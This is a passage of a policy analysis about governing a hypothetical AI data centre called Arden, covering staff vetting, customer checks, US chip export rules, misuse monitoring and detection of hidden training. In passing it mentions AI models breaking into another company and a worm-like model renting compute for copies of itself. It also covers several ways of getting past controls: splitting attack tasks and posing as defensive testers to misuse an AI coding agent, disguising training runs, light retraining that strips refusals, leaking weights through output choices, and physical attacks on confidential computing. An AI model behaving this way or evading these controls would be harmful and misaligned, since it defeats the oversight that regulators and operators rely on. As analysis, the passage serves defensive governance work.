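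The AI Act relies on the EU's general whistleblower directive, which covers contractors, subcontractors' staff and relatives who might suffer retaliation. That coverage would suit a site like Arden well, but the directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and the UK, Japan, South Korea, Canada and the UAE are outside the EU.

In June, two US senators proposed an amendment to the annual defence bill that would protect contractors as well as employees who report a "substantial and specific" danger. Even if it passes, it may not cover Arden, because American courts usually assume that a statute applies only within the United States unless Congress says otherwise. Protection for the people who work in the building therefore has to come mainly from the host country's law.

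### A vetting rule for both aims

A host could combine these points in one rule, written into its law where possible and into the investment approval where not:

- The rule covers everyone who could copy the weights or change a safeguard, whoever employs them and wherever they log in.
- Checks look at identity, finances and outside jobs, and the checkers repeat them when someone's access grows. Nationality alone is not a ground for refusal, and anyone refused can appeal.
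- A fixed number of host inspectors and independent evaluators get clearance before the site opens. The companies cannot withdraw it because they dislike a finding.
- Switching off a safeguard, or running a model without one, needs approval from someone outside the team that wants it. The log of such approvals goes to the regulator.
- Each AI agent has its own account, cannot widen its own permissions and goes through fresh tests whenever the developer changes the underlying model.
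- Staff, contractors and evaluators may take a safety concern to a named host authority with people cleared to hear secrets. No confidentiality agreement can prevent this, and the host punishes retaliation.

The companies could accept most of this with little extra burden, because a well-run site needs the checks, accounts and logs anyway. The US government would probably resist the nationality clause and the channel to a foreign authority, so the host should settle both before construction begins.

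## Whether knowing the customer reveals what is being built

Arden's customers work remotely and need no building pass, so staff vetting doesn't cover them. The cloud company runs a know-your-customer (KYC) check on them instead. American export law now depends heavily on who customers are and who owns them, but gives hardly any weight to what they will do with the chips. The licence terms reported for Microsoft's UAE site have the same gap.

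### The 2023 proposal

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) proposed that companies renting out computing power should check their customers as banks do, for both security and safety reasons. At the time, American cloud companies did not have to verify a customer's identity before giving it access to advanced chips.

The scheme relies on billing data that a cloud company already has. The company charges by the chip-hour and can convert chip-hours into the total number of operations a customer has used. Egan and Heim suggested warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold, and a customer that reached the threshold without passing a full check would lose access. They suggested setting the threshold at roughly the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, which was OpenAI's best model at the time, and adjusting it as training methods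 improved. Only a handful of models had used that much. They also expected few borderline cases, because most customers use either about as much computing power as a frontier developer or far less.

In the full check, the cloud company would:

- collect the customer's registration papers and the names of its directors, and compare them with government registries;
- identify everyone who owns at least a quarter of the company or has substantial control over it;
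- ask for a general description of the purpose, and for details of anyone to whom the customer will sublet the chips;
- keep watching for changes, such as signs of training by a customer that had said it would only run a finished model.

The company would report to the government only those customers that fit a high-risk profile. Most of the profile's warning signs concern security, such as a place on a sanctions list, directors with ties to a country of concern, or money from an unclear source. The company would also report customers for another sign, a request for far more computing power than the best current models need, which matters for safety whoever makes it.

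Egan and Heim also mention a safety benefit that seems more important now than it did in 2023. An AI model that behaved like a computer worm might try to rent computing power for copies of itself, and requiring every customer to be a genuine legal entity would make that harder. But a threshold that exempted small customers would also exempt the worm. A model with one terabyte of weights fits in the memory of about 13 Nvidia H100 chips, far below any sensible threshold for frontier training. Catching it would require a lighter identity check on every account, and even that would fail if the model used a stolen identity or paid somebody to sign up.

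The weakest part of the scheme is the question about purpose, as Egan and Heim admit. A cloud company can collect a statement from the customer but often can't verify it, because it has promised not to look at the customer's data. Its usage records can help it distinguish training from inference, but not identify the kind of model involved. The scheme also leaves out large-scale inference, and it would miss smaller specialised models, some of which already raise concerns about biochemical weapons.

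Customer checks also miss a company that trains on its own chips, because it has no provider to check it. If Arden's cloud company trained its own model there, the largest run on the site might involve no customer. Egan and Heim suggest that such companies could keep equivalent records, and a host should insist that they do.

### The measures of January 2024 and January 2026

The US Commerce Department proposed a similar rule in January 2024. It would have required American cloud companies to verify the identity of their foreign customers and report any that were training a large model that could help with malicious cyber activity. The reporting duty, an unusual attempt to find out what customers were building, was based on Executive Order 14110, which President Trump later revoked. The identity checks were based on an order Trump had signed in 2021, so they had a better chance of surviving,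 but the Department does not appear to have put either part into force.

Under the short-lived AI Diffusion Rule, cloud companies were in some cases to ask the narrower question of whether a customer intended to export the model it trained (Trade Compliance Resource Hub, *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion*, 2025). That question concerns where the model goes rather than what it can do.

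KYC did enter export law in January 2026, through a rule that made it easier to sell some advanced chips to China and Macau. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) covers Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips. The Bureau used to presume that it would refuse licences for these sales, and now considers them case by case. In return, the seller must describe the buyer's KYC procedures and physical security, and list any remote customers from China, Macau, Belarus, Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia or Venezuela. A buyer that rents out the chips may not pass model weights trained on them to anyone not disclosed in the licence application, unless the Bureau agrees. It also may not give military users or weapons programmes remote access to anything trained on the chips.

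These terms still apply after a model's training ends, unlike most identity checks, but they restrict only who can receive the model, not what it can do. An independent American laboratory must test a sample of chips from each shipment to confirm that they are no more powerful than the seller claims, but nobody has to test the models.

The terms apply only to chips exported to China and Macau, so they would not cover Arden. A cloud company in Shanghai that buys H200s therefore has to promise more about its customers' models than one in Manchester usually would.

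### The remote-access rule of November 2026

Until last month, Chinese companies could legally rent chips that they were not allowed to buy. The Bureau decided in 2009 that providing computing power over a network was not an export, and it confirmed this in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). Tan (2026), in *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute*, an article for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, gives two examples. INF Tech, a start-up in Shanghai, reportedly used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent, a Chinese technology company, made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for access to 15,000 Blackwell B200s. The Japanese company presumably knew who its customer was, but a KYC check would not have stopped the deal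 because no law forbade it.

The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 restricts such deals by controlling the chips rather than the rental contract. Suppose one of Arden's smaller customers is a local games studio whose ultimate parent company is in Shenzhen, and the cloud company wants to order more chips. Morrison Foerster sets out when somebody would need a licence.

1. **The transaction.** The duty falls on whoever exports the chips, re-exports them or transfers them within a country. It applies worldwide, so it covers Arden even if the host state is one to which chips normally travel without a licence.
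2. **The customer.** The rule concerns companies that have their headquarters, or whose ultimate parent has its headquarters, in Macau or in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The studio counts, even if everyone who works there is a citizen of the host state.
3. **The amount.** The data centre must provide such companies with more than 12,000,000 total processing performance (TPP), the US measure of a chip's computing power. The wording suggests that the computing power of all such customers is added together, so the studio's share could matter even if it is small.
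4. **Linked data centres.** Sites that share resources, balance their workloads and copy data between them as a single system count as one. The cloud company therefore cannot stay under the limit by spreading the studio's work over Arden and a connected site next door.
5. **Knowledge.** The exporter must know, at the time of the transaction, that the chips will go to this use. US export law defines knowledge broadly. It includes awareness that something is highly probable, and officials can infer it from a company's deliberate avoidance of the facts.

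The last condition gives the cloud company a strong reason to find out who owns the studio, but no reason to find out what the studio is making.

The rule can apply without a new shipment. If Arden's chips first served only local firms and the cloud company later rented enough of them to Chinese-owned ones, that change of use would require a licence. Data centres that already provided such services before the rule appeared have 90 days from its effective date, until 17 February 2027, to obtain a licence, or they may "face future export restrictions". Morrison Foerster says some of the Bureau's assertions about whether earlier services were legal are contestable. The Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January.

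The rule separately requires a licence for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, whatever the chips are for. *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026) quotes the Bureau's reason as "a higher-than-normal risk of diversion". Because the rule exempts American-owned companies, subject to monthly reports, a Malaysian cloud company needs a licence for chips that an American competitor in Malaysia can import without one. Using American ownership as a sign of good behaviour is reasonable if the worry is smuggling to China, but it isn't evidence that the owner trains its models carefully.

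The rule also exempts the recommendation systems of online shops and social media companies. This exemption is the only part of the rule that depends on what a customer does with the chips, and it loosens the control.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) states that the rule, written by the Treasury and the National Security Council, is meant to stop companies from getting round the limits on chip shipments by using data centres in third countries. Despite its title, the announcement contains nothing about the safety of the models that anyone might train.

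### What 12,000,000 TPP can train

An H100 has about 15,800 TPP, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. This figure must be converted before it can be compared with the thresholds in safety laws, because TPP measures speed and those laws use the total number of operations that go into a model. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ (ten trillion trillion) operations. California's Senate Bill 53 applies to models above 10²⁶ operations, ten times as many.

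TPP is the number of operations per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of each operation. Developers have commonly trained models with 16-bit operations, for which a TPP of 12,000,000 means 750,000 trillion operations per second. Chips spend much of a real training run waiting for data. If they achieve 40% of their full speed, they perform 3 × 10¹⁷ useful operations per second, and a run of 10²⁵ operations takes about 13 months.

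The table shows the same calculation for some larger amounts of computing power, with each Blackwell chip counted as a B200, at about 36,000 TPP.

| Computing power | Time for 10²⁵ operations | Time for 10²⁶ operations |
|---|---|---|
| 760 H100s (the US threshold) | 13 months | Over ten years |
| 2,300 Blackwell chips (INF Tech) | 8 weeks | 18 months |
| 15,000 B200s (Tencent) | 9 days | 12 weeks |
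| Equivalent of 253,000 H100s (first phase of Stargate UAE) | 28 hours | 12 days |

Developers who train with 8-bit operations could roughly halve these times, but the comparison would look much the same. A Chinese-owned customer reaches the limit with an amount of computing power that would take over a year to train a model big enough for the European threshold. A customer from anywhere else has no limit at all under the remote-access test. OpenAI could use the whole first phase of Stargate UAE to pass California's threshold in less than two weeks, and the test would not apply. (Chips for the UAE need an export licence anyway, but for a different reason.)

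The low figure makes some sense for security. With 760 H100s, a company can adapt an existing model for military use or run a finished one for many users, and neither job needs close to 10²⁵ operations. American officials have also become stricter about what counts as a small amount of computing power. Faegre Drinker (2025) explained that the AI Diffusion Rule had a licence exception for up to 26,900,000 TPP a year per recipient, on the grounds that so little posed no significant risk to national security. That is more than twice the new threshold, although the older figure limited yearly shipments and the new one limits the computing power a site provides.

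A host shouldn't use either type of threshold for the other's purpose. Requiring a safety plan from everyone who rents 760 H100s would burden many companies that pose no unusual danger. If the host let Chinese-owned companies rent freely up to 10²⁵ operations, it would break with American policy and might lose its chips. According to Stan, countries that tolerate evasion could face penalties such as import restrictions and new licence requirements.

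### What banks and Megaspeed show about identity checks

Thresholds give people a reason to stay just below them. American banks have to report cash transactions above $10,000 a day, and customers responded by splitting their money among several days or accounts, a practice known as structuring. A company could similarly rent 700 H100s from each of ten unconnected providers and stay below the limit at each one. Egan and Heim point out that frontier developers prefer one large, tightly connected cluster, so structuring would make a big training run slow and awkward. It would hinder a company much less if it wanted to run finished models or train several smaller ones.

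Providers could catch this by comparing their customer lists, but competitors that share such information may break American antitrust law. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what the law allows and cryptographic methods that reveal only the customers two companies have in common.

Banking history also shows that a rule achieves little unless it is enforced. American regulators hardly enforced the reporting rules from 1972 to 1985, and few banks complied. After the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985, reports rose sharply, and so did customers' efforts to avoid being reported. Shell companies remained a problem for decades. Egan and Heim hoped that a new rule requiring American companies to disclose their real owners, due to take effect in 2024, would also help cloud companies, but the Treasury exempted domestic companies in March 2025.

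In 2022, American institutions spent an estimated $40.7 billion complying with rules against financial crime. Checks on a few dozen large AI customers would cost far less. But the banking figures measure spending and paperwork, not how much crime the checks prevented. Banks also have international support that cloud companies lack. An intergovernmental body sets common standards and names countries that fail to meet them, and 166 national financial intelligence units exchange information.

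Megaspeed, a data-centre company in Singapore, is the best-known test of identity checks in AI so far. US officials suspected it of helping Chinese customers get or use restricted Nvidia chips. AiSeek's *US blacklists Megaspeed and six other Southeast Asian companies* (2026) reports that the Commerce Department began investigating in 2024 and that American and Singaporean officials inspected the company in June 2025. This is an automated news summary, so it is a weaker source than the others here. Megaspeed has maintained that its business is lawful.

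For months, Commerce did not put Megaspeed on the Entity List, its register of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American goods. Rhodium Group's *Recursive Self-Denial*, published in December 2026, recounts reports that Commerce paused its inquiry after Nvidia's top lawyer contacted the Bureau. Megaspeed was still not on the list on 10 November, when the Justice Department already had a criminal investigation under way (EconoTimes, *U.S. Commerce Has Not Added Megaspeed to Trade Blacklist*, 2026). Jensen Huang then resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after admitting an affair with a former Megaspeed executive. Commerce added Megaspeed to the list on 23 November (Revell, *Trump admin adds Megaspeed to Commerce Department trade blacklist after Nvidia scandal*, 2026).

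The listing covers seven companies in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand, two of which share an alias. Bot Mutiny's *Commerce Adds Megaspeed and Six Other Companies to Entity List* (2026) notes that the Bureau cited a "significant risk" of diversion but did not assert that any had happened. The case therefore can't prove that an identity check let a smuggler through. It is better evidence about enforcement, since officials seem to have had suspicions for about two years before they acted. A cloud company that checked its customers against the Entity List during that time would have found no match for Megaspeed.

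The reported investigations all concern where the chips and their computing power went, so even if they confirm every suspicion, they may never establish what anyone trained.

### The debate over cloud controls

Supporters of the new controls argue that a Chinese company barred from buying a chip because of what it could do with the chip should also be barred from renting the same chip over the internet. Tan adds that closing this route gives Washington more bargaining power, because permission to buy chips is worth more when there is no other way to use them.

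Most of the objections Tan collects concern consequences and timing. Washington can cut off remote access only once, and may want to save the threat for a more dangerous moment. China controls 93% of the world's magnet manufacturing and has already retaliated against American controls by limiting rare earth exports. Cloud companies would have to do most of the customer checks, since the Bureau already struggles to enforce controls on the chips themselves. Some foreign data centres might switch to Chinese chips to avoid the trouble.

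In 2023, Egan and Heim made another argument against a complete ban. Nobody can recall a chip after selling it, but a cloud company can cut off a customer instantly, and until then it knows how much computing power the customer uses. They favored starting with KYC checks to learn what Chinese customers were doing, then restricting only the worrying cases. In her 2025 report for CNAS, Egan still wanted to promote American computing power abroad, with clear security standards. The November rule is much harsher than that, at least towards Chinese-owned customers.

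Tan proposes a middle course. The government would apply strict KYC rules to companies on the Entity List and their affiliates, audit customers above a certain amount of computing power, and examine licence applications only for clusters big enough to train a frontier model. The Bureau chose a far lower threshold. One objection in Tan's article is that INF Tech had orders of magnitude fewer chips than it would need to train a new frontier model. That is true of the largest models today, but 2,300 Blackwell chips could pass the EU's threshold for systemic risk in about eight weeks, so the case matters more for safety than it appears to in a debate about national rivalry.

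Most of this debate is about the US rivalry with China. *New Export Controls on Remote Access* (Kurland, 2026), from CSIS, considers the consequences for industry and for competition with China. Rhodium Group reports the one argument that would make an identity rule a safety measure in itself. Anthropic and others who favour strict controls think that AI may soon be able to build its own successors, and that developers may need to slow down when it does. They think the United States can risk slowing down only if China does too, so keeping chips from Chinese companies would allow time for caution.

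Rhodium Group estimates that if Washington enforced the limits on remote access, stopped smuggling and withdrew the H200 licences, American computing power in 2027 would be 12 times that of Chinese companies, rather than six times. By 2030 the lead could be anywhere from five to 17 times, depending mainly on how many chips China makes itself.

A lead of that size would give American developers time, but the rule doesn't require them to use it for safety. They could just as well train larger models sooner. (Anthropic would also benefit commercially if its Chinese competitors had fewer chips.) The argument is worth taking seriously in Washington, where officials could combine the controls with limits on American developers. It is much less reassuring for Arden's host, because the host can't decide how the lead is used and its largest tenant is one of the companies that would have to slow down.

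### The question to add

A host that wants its customer checks to serve safety has three obvious questions to choose from.

| Question to the customer | What the answer would reveal | Whether the cloud company can check it | Cost in privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| What do you want the chips for? | The customer's stated intention | Only roughly | Moderate, since it discloses business plans |
| How large will the training run be? | Whether the model is likely to come under a safety law | Largely, from its billing records | Low, because it already has the records |
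| Which dangers will you test for, and what result would make you stop? | Whether anyone has a plan for managing the risks | No, a regulator has to judge it | High, since a plan may describe secret methods and weaknesses |

Only the question about a safety plan turns an identity check into a safety check. The size of the run helps decide who has to answer it. A customer's stated purpose is the least valuable of the three, because careless and careful developers would both say they were training a general-purpose model. But if the statement later proves false, the cloud company has grounds to close the account.

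Billing records can overstate the size of a training run. Developers run many experiments before and during the main run, and Egan and Heim estimate that developers' total use may be two to four times the computation that goes into the final model. A customer billed for 10²⁵ operations may therefore have trained a model well below the European threshold. The host could ask the customer to declare the size of its run, and use the cloud company's records to check that the declaration isn't too low.

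A bigger difficulty is that a training run can move too fast for the regulator to act on a warning. Warnings at 50% and 80% of a threshold were sensible when a large run took months. With the computing power of Stargate UAE's first phase, a developer would reach 50% of 10²⁵ operations after 14 hours and 80% after 22. A developer with that much computing power should submit its plan before it gets access to the chips, and update it before each new frontier run.

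The plan should go to the host's regulator, not the cloud company. Several of the largest cloud companies train their own models, so a tenant would be handing its plans to a competitor. American cloud companies are also subject to US intelligence law, which, as Tan explains, allows the government to collect information from them about foreigners abroad. A local developer at Arden might reasonably object to keeping its research plans with such a company. The regulator could issue a receipt, which is all the cloud company would need to see before starting the run. This would mostly limit the developer's loss of privacy to one public body, though it would also make that body an attractive target for spies.

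A safety question should disrupt trade less than the American rule. EconoTimes' *China Warns of Countermeasures Over U.S. Data-Center Chip Rule* (2026) reports that China's Commerce Ministry threatened countermeasures within days of the rule's release, and data centres in Southeast Asia stand to lose Chinese customers who, Tan notes, often sign contracts for five to seven years. A safety question that applied to every customer above 10²⁵ operations would not single out any country. It would affect a handful of companies, most of which already prepare such plans for their own use or for European and Californian regulators. The main danger is that one of them would choose a host that asked for less, so several hosts have good reason to adopt the same question together.

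Before a Chinese shop can benefit from the exemption in the American rule, someone has to establish that the shop is running a recommendation system. The same cloud company could ask its other large customers whether they are training a frontier model. The rule therefore makes it hard for American officials to maintain that cloud companies should not ask what their customers are building.

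## Whether misuse can be monitored on machines the operator cannot read

A developer can submit an excellent safety plan and still have customers who use its model to plan attacks. At Arden, neither the host government nor the cloud company is well placed to detect this misuse, because only whoever serves the model can read what users ask it. The encryption that hides the weights from the host also prevents the host from inspecting the machines to check what the developer says about misuse.

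### What each party can see

| Layer | Who sees it | What it can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | Site operator | Whether the chips are busy, and probably whether they are training | Which model is running, or for whom |
| Billing | Cloud company | Who rents how many chips and for how long, which limits the size of any training run | What the customer ran |
| Network traffic | Cloud company | How much data moves, and between which machines | What encrypted data contain |
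| Chip activity | Cloud company, unless encryption blocks it | How hard the chips and their memory are working | The purpose of the work |
| Prompts and outputs | Whoever serves the model | A user seeking help with an attack | Who the user really is, or what he does with the answer |

According to Heim and colleagues, customers can hardly falsify the billing records, but they can distort the signals from the chips and the network, though doing so would probably slow their computation. A large training run is fairly easy to recognise if nobody disguises it, because tens of thousands of chips work at a steady rate and exchange data in regular patterns, with little traffic to the internet. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026) adds that training can keep thousands of chips near full power for days or months, whereas the power used for inference varies at random.

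The last row of the table depends on who serves the model. Arden's main tenant serves its own model, so it can see the prompts. But one of the smaller customers could rent a few chips and run a model that anyone can download. If that customer were planning an attack, nobody else would see the prompts, and the cloud company's records would show a small, ordinary account doing inference.

### The espionage campaign of September 2025

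Anthropic reported in November 2025 that hackers had used Claude Code, its programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks and government agencies. A few of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic judged with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the hackers, and estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the work. The hackers split the attacks into tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude that it was doing defensive testing for a cybersecurity firm. Anthropic noticed the activity in mid-September, investigated for ten days, banned the accounts and notified victims.

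The companies that supplied the computing power would have seen almost nothing unusual. Their customer was Anthropic, which would have passed any identity check, and the chips were doing inference, as expected. Claude Code runs its commands on the user's side, so the traffic to the victims would not have come from the data centre.

The hackers' share of the work was also tiny. Anthropic said the hackers made thousands of requests, often several per second. Suppose they made five a second and each produced 1,000 tokens, the words and word fragments that a model writes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a cluster of 200,000 chips that produces 400 million tokens a second. The hackers would account for 1/80,000 of that output, too little to show up on a power meter or a bill.

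The case is good evidence that a developer can catch a state-backed group, but it gives no idea of how many others got through.

### Known adversaries and dangerous requests

Security analysts usually start with a list of known hacking groups, front companies and internet addresses, and search the records for matches. This needs little access to what people write, but it misses adversaries with convincing false identities and dangerous people who are not on the list.

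Safety monitoring starts with the activity. A request for help making a nerve agent is dangerous whoever sends it, so the developer has to screen everyone's requests, including those from customers whose identities are not in doubt. Screening can still miss an attack split into innocent-looking pieces. Both methods were useful in the Chinese case, because suspicious activity revealed the campaign and knowledge of hacking groups helped identify who was behind it.

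Screening everyone produces many more false alarms than searching for known spies. Suppose one conversation in 100,000 is malicious, and a filter catches 99% of those but wrongly flags 1% of the rest. Out of ten million conversations, it would catch 99 malicious ones and flag about 100,000 innocent ones. If people reviewed every alert, they would read about a thousand innocent conversations for each malicious one. A second, more careful filter can reduce how many innocent conversations they read, but safety monitoring will still intrude on more innocent people than a search for known spies does, so it needs stronger privacy rules.

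### What confidential computing hides

Confidential computing hides the weights from the operator, along with users' prompts and the model's answers. The encryption also covers the links between chips, and the operator never holds the keys.

The slowdown from confidential computing has fallen far enough that developers can reasonably ask for it. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, found that it slowed well-configured inference by about 1–3% and training on eight chips by 10–13%. They work for a confidential computing company, and they measured the slowdown, not whether the protection holds. VentureBeat reports that Nvidia's Vera Rubin NVL72 extends the encryption across a rack of 72 AI chips and 36 ordinary processors.

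RAND's SL4 includes confidential computing, so a host that demands SL4 is demanding machines its own inspectors can't read. Anthropic notes that confidential computing also disables debugging tools such as traces and counters, which makes it impossible to monitor what a program is doing. According to NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model*, the operator can still switch a machine off, block its network or refuse to start it. Arden's cloud company could therefore stop misuse that somebody else reported, but would be unlikely to discover misuse itself.

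This loss is smaller than it may seem, because the large cloud companies already promise not to look at customers' data except in limited circumstances. The host does lose the option of ordering a search, which it would need if it suspected the developer of lying.

The protection is weaker against someone who can touch the machine. In 2025 researchers disclosed two attacks, TEE.fail and Battering RAM, which extract secrets using a small device inserted between a computer's memory modules and their slots. Fixing the weakness means changing the processor, and *TEE Anchor* (2026) calls waiting for that unrealistic. Guards can help keep attackers away from the machine, but the cloud provider must then be trustworthy, as *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) points out. A hostile host government might get an agent to a server at Arden, while a law-abiding regulator would not try, so confidential computing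 hides a machine's activity more reliably from an honest overseer than from a dishonest one.

### Monitoring by the developer, with outside tests

The most mature approach is for the developer to monitor use and outsiders to test that monitoring. Developers already screen requests and ban accounts. However, the host has to trust their reports, and METR's review of Anthropic showed that public evidence can make a company's monitoring look better than it is. That review concerned models' own behaviour, but a host has no reason to assume that monitoring of users is easier to judge from outside.

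Auditors could test a developer's misuse monitoring without reading anybody's conversations. They would open accounts under false names, send harmful requests, including attacks split into pieces, and count how many the developer caught. If it caught 180 out of 200, its true detection rate for attacks of that kind would probably be between 85% and 94%. The auditors would learn little about how well it catches tricks they hadn't thought of. The developer would need to agree to the test without knowing which accounts were involved.

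This arrangement works only while the developer can see the prompts. Gloria Z (2026), in *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance*, describes AI services from Apple, Google, WhatsApp and Tinfoil that use confidential computing to keep users' data from the company providing the service. If Arden's tenant offered a similar service, it would see no more than the cloud company does unless it built the monitoring into the protected software.

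### Telling training from inference

Encryption does not hide a machine's electricity use, so a meter outside the machine should still work. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential computing left energy use unchanged or slightly lower.

Training leaves two clues. About once a second, the chips alternate between hard computation and a quieter phase in which they exchange results. Training also uses about three times as much energy as inference for the same amount of text, because it requires working backwards to adjust the model's weights, according to Rahman and Tajdari (2026) in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*. They used the chips' built-in counters, which report power, temperature, memory use and similar figures once a second.

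Two other groups studied power measurements taken from outside. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) clamped a probe around the power cables of a single chip. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) simulated a meter on a whole data centre and a program that follows the one-second rhythm as it drifts.

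| Method | Tested on | Overall result | Against the hardest disguise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built-in counters (Rahman and Tajdari) | Nine types of chip | 98.2% accuracy | 43–87% detected, if the classifier had not seen that disguise |
| Probe on the power cable (Gargiulo and Kulp) | One H200 chip, 17 AI models | 97% accuracy | 48–88% detected, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Meter on the whole site (Kimpson and colleagues) | Simulated data | At least 96% of undisguised training detected | At least 87% of runs detected over a day |

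Disguising training slowed it by 28–69% in Gargiulo and Kulp's tests, and the best way to fool the site meter required 93–267% more computation to train an equally good model.

The site meter would be the easiest to install at Arden, because it can sit on an incoming cable and needs only two readings a second. A cloud company can more easily read the built-in counters, but its software could forge the readings if the company had something to hide. The meter's readings should be assessed over a day or so, because with a 1% false-alarm rate for each five-minute period, an honest site would trigger about three alarms a day. Kimpson and colleagues cut the rate to 0.1% per run by combining a day's readings. Other machinery with a similar rhythm could still set off the meter's alarm.

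Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, thought that classifying work from measurements like power use would probably be difficult against a determined state. The newer results are encouraging, but none involved a state trying to hide a run in a real data centre.

They also concern only whether training can be detected. Arden's tenant trains openly, so the host learns little from detecting it. The method is more useful in a building that is supposed to do only inference, but even there it detects undeclared training, not misuse. In both sets of tests on real chips, the hardest training to detect was a few updates to a small set of added weights, hidden among ordinary inference. Light retraining of that kind can be enough to remove a model's refusals. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that the boundary between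 training and inference may become unreliable as companies get more out of computation after the main training run.

For a building used only for inference, Scher and Thiergart suggest physically limiting the connections, so that chips within a group of, say, 128 would have fast links to each other but very slow links outside the group. Text could get out, but not the much larger volumes of data that chips must exchange in a big training run. This would need only minor changes to existing technology, and nobody would have to read the tenant's code.

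### Signed statements of what is running

Confidential computing could also help with monitoring, because the hardware can prove which software it has started. As the machine boots, it computes a hash of each piece of software, a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters it. The chip signs these fingerprints with a secret key installed at the factory. An inspector can then remotely check the signature against the chip maker's certificate and compare the fingerprints with those of the approved software.

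Gloria Z proposes making a misuse filter part of that software. Every request would have to pass through the filter, and the host could confirm that it was running without seeing any prompts. Companies already use signed statements in their private AI services, so they are paying for much of the engineering.

The signature proves that the approved filter is running, but not that it works well, so somebody has to test the filter first. The largest models also don't fit in one protected machine. Gloria Z thinks the biggest problem is checking the hardware, because the arrangement depends on the chip's maker. Arden's host would have to trust an American company's chip and key, even in a dispute with an American tenant.

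A filter that retains nothing from each conversation would also have trouble detecting the Chinese group's method, since the pieces look suspicious only together. The protected software could keep a record for each account and raise an alarm when the pieces together looked suspicious, but there must then be rules on who may open the record and when.

*Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes a more ambitious version, in which a tamper-resistant processor next to each AI chip would issue receipts showing which data the chip processed and how. Scher and Thiergart estimated in 2024 that one form of this could be ready in under two years, but *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* described the broader design in April 2026 as still at an early stage.

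### Recording what goes in and out

Cankaya and colleagues propose keeping evidence of everything that enters or leaves a data centre, without showing it to the inspector.

1. Devices on the cables copy all the traffic and compute hashes of it.
2. A gateway removes places where the operator could hide a message, such as spare fields in the data packets or the exact timing of each packet.
3. The inspector receives only the hashes, and the developer stores the original data.
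4. Later, the inspector picks some of the hashes and demands the originals. A separate secure cluster re-runs the work to see whether it matches.

The developer can't edit its records afterwards, because the hashes would no longer match. Neither side has to trust a processor that the other controls, since each can watch the signals on the optical fibres for itself.

Nobody has tested the full design. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. A serious weakness is that the same model can give slightly different answers to the same question, so an operator could hide information in the choice between them. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that a fully used cluster of 200,000 chips could leak 40 megabits per second this way, enough to transfer a terabyte of weights in less than three days. Making the models' answers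 exactly repeatable would prevent most of this leakage.

Random checks would work well against a developer that misreported many records. If it had misreported one in a thousand, 3,200 checks would expose it with 96% probability. But random checks would be nearly useless for finding a user who made very few of the requests. If the hackers in the earlier example made one request in 80,000, the same number of checks would have about a 4% chance of including any of their requests. The hashes would be much more valuable after a tip-off, when the inspector knows which records to demand and wants to confirm they are genuine.

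### Surveillance and commercial espionage

One reader of Gloria Z's post objected that such systems make it "drastically easier to get government surveillance of everyone". The objection is serious because once every request passes through a filter, a government can ask to change what the filter looks for. Arden's host might add political dissent to a list that began with nerve agents. Any police force that could get a court order would also be tempted to seek the developer's stored originals.

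One reply to this in the comments on *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* was that people already tell AI companies their secrets with very little protection against misuse. A service that provably hides conversations from its own staff would be an improvement. Signed statements add a further safeguard, because users' software could detect a secretly altered filter by its different fingerprint. They would not stop a government from changing the filter openly, so the list of dangers needs to be in a law that is hard to amend.

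Lu (2025), in *Compute Monitoring*, argues that if the US government forces cloud companies to hand over data that customers have encrypted, this may be an unconstitutional search, and that forcing them to build decryption tools is probably compelled speech. The government could probably require them to report how much computing power a customer used and for how long. The US constitution does not bind Arden's host, but the same limits would suit it, with the cloud company reporting the amount of computing used but not the content.

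Quantities can also be commercially sensitive. A rival who knows when a large training run starts and ends can estimate when to expect the next model. More detailed measurements could reveal much more. Gargiulo and Kulp point to earlier attacks that used physical signals to recover models' designs and weights, or the text that users had typed. However, their classifier lost little accuracy when they kept only one reading in 256, and a site meter needs far fewer readings than that. A host should therefore install the slowest instrument that provides the information it needs.

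*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also proposes vetting and restricting the instruments, monitoring only projects that use thousands of chips for months, and requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. At Arden, the readings should go to the safety regulator and not to the host's intelligence service, which has its own reasons to want to know what the tenant and its users are doing.

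## Whether one incident report can serve both purposes

Monitoring at Arden helps the host only if somebody tells the host what the monitors found. Many governments already make companies report break-ins, and a few now make AI developers report dangerous behaviour by their models. A single report for both would save work and could let a regulator connect events that look unrelated to the companies involved. But a break-in and a model's dangerous behaviour may be discovered at different companies at different times, as happened in July 2026 when OpenAI's models broke into the AI company Hugging Face.

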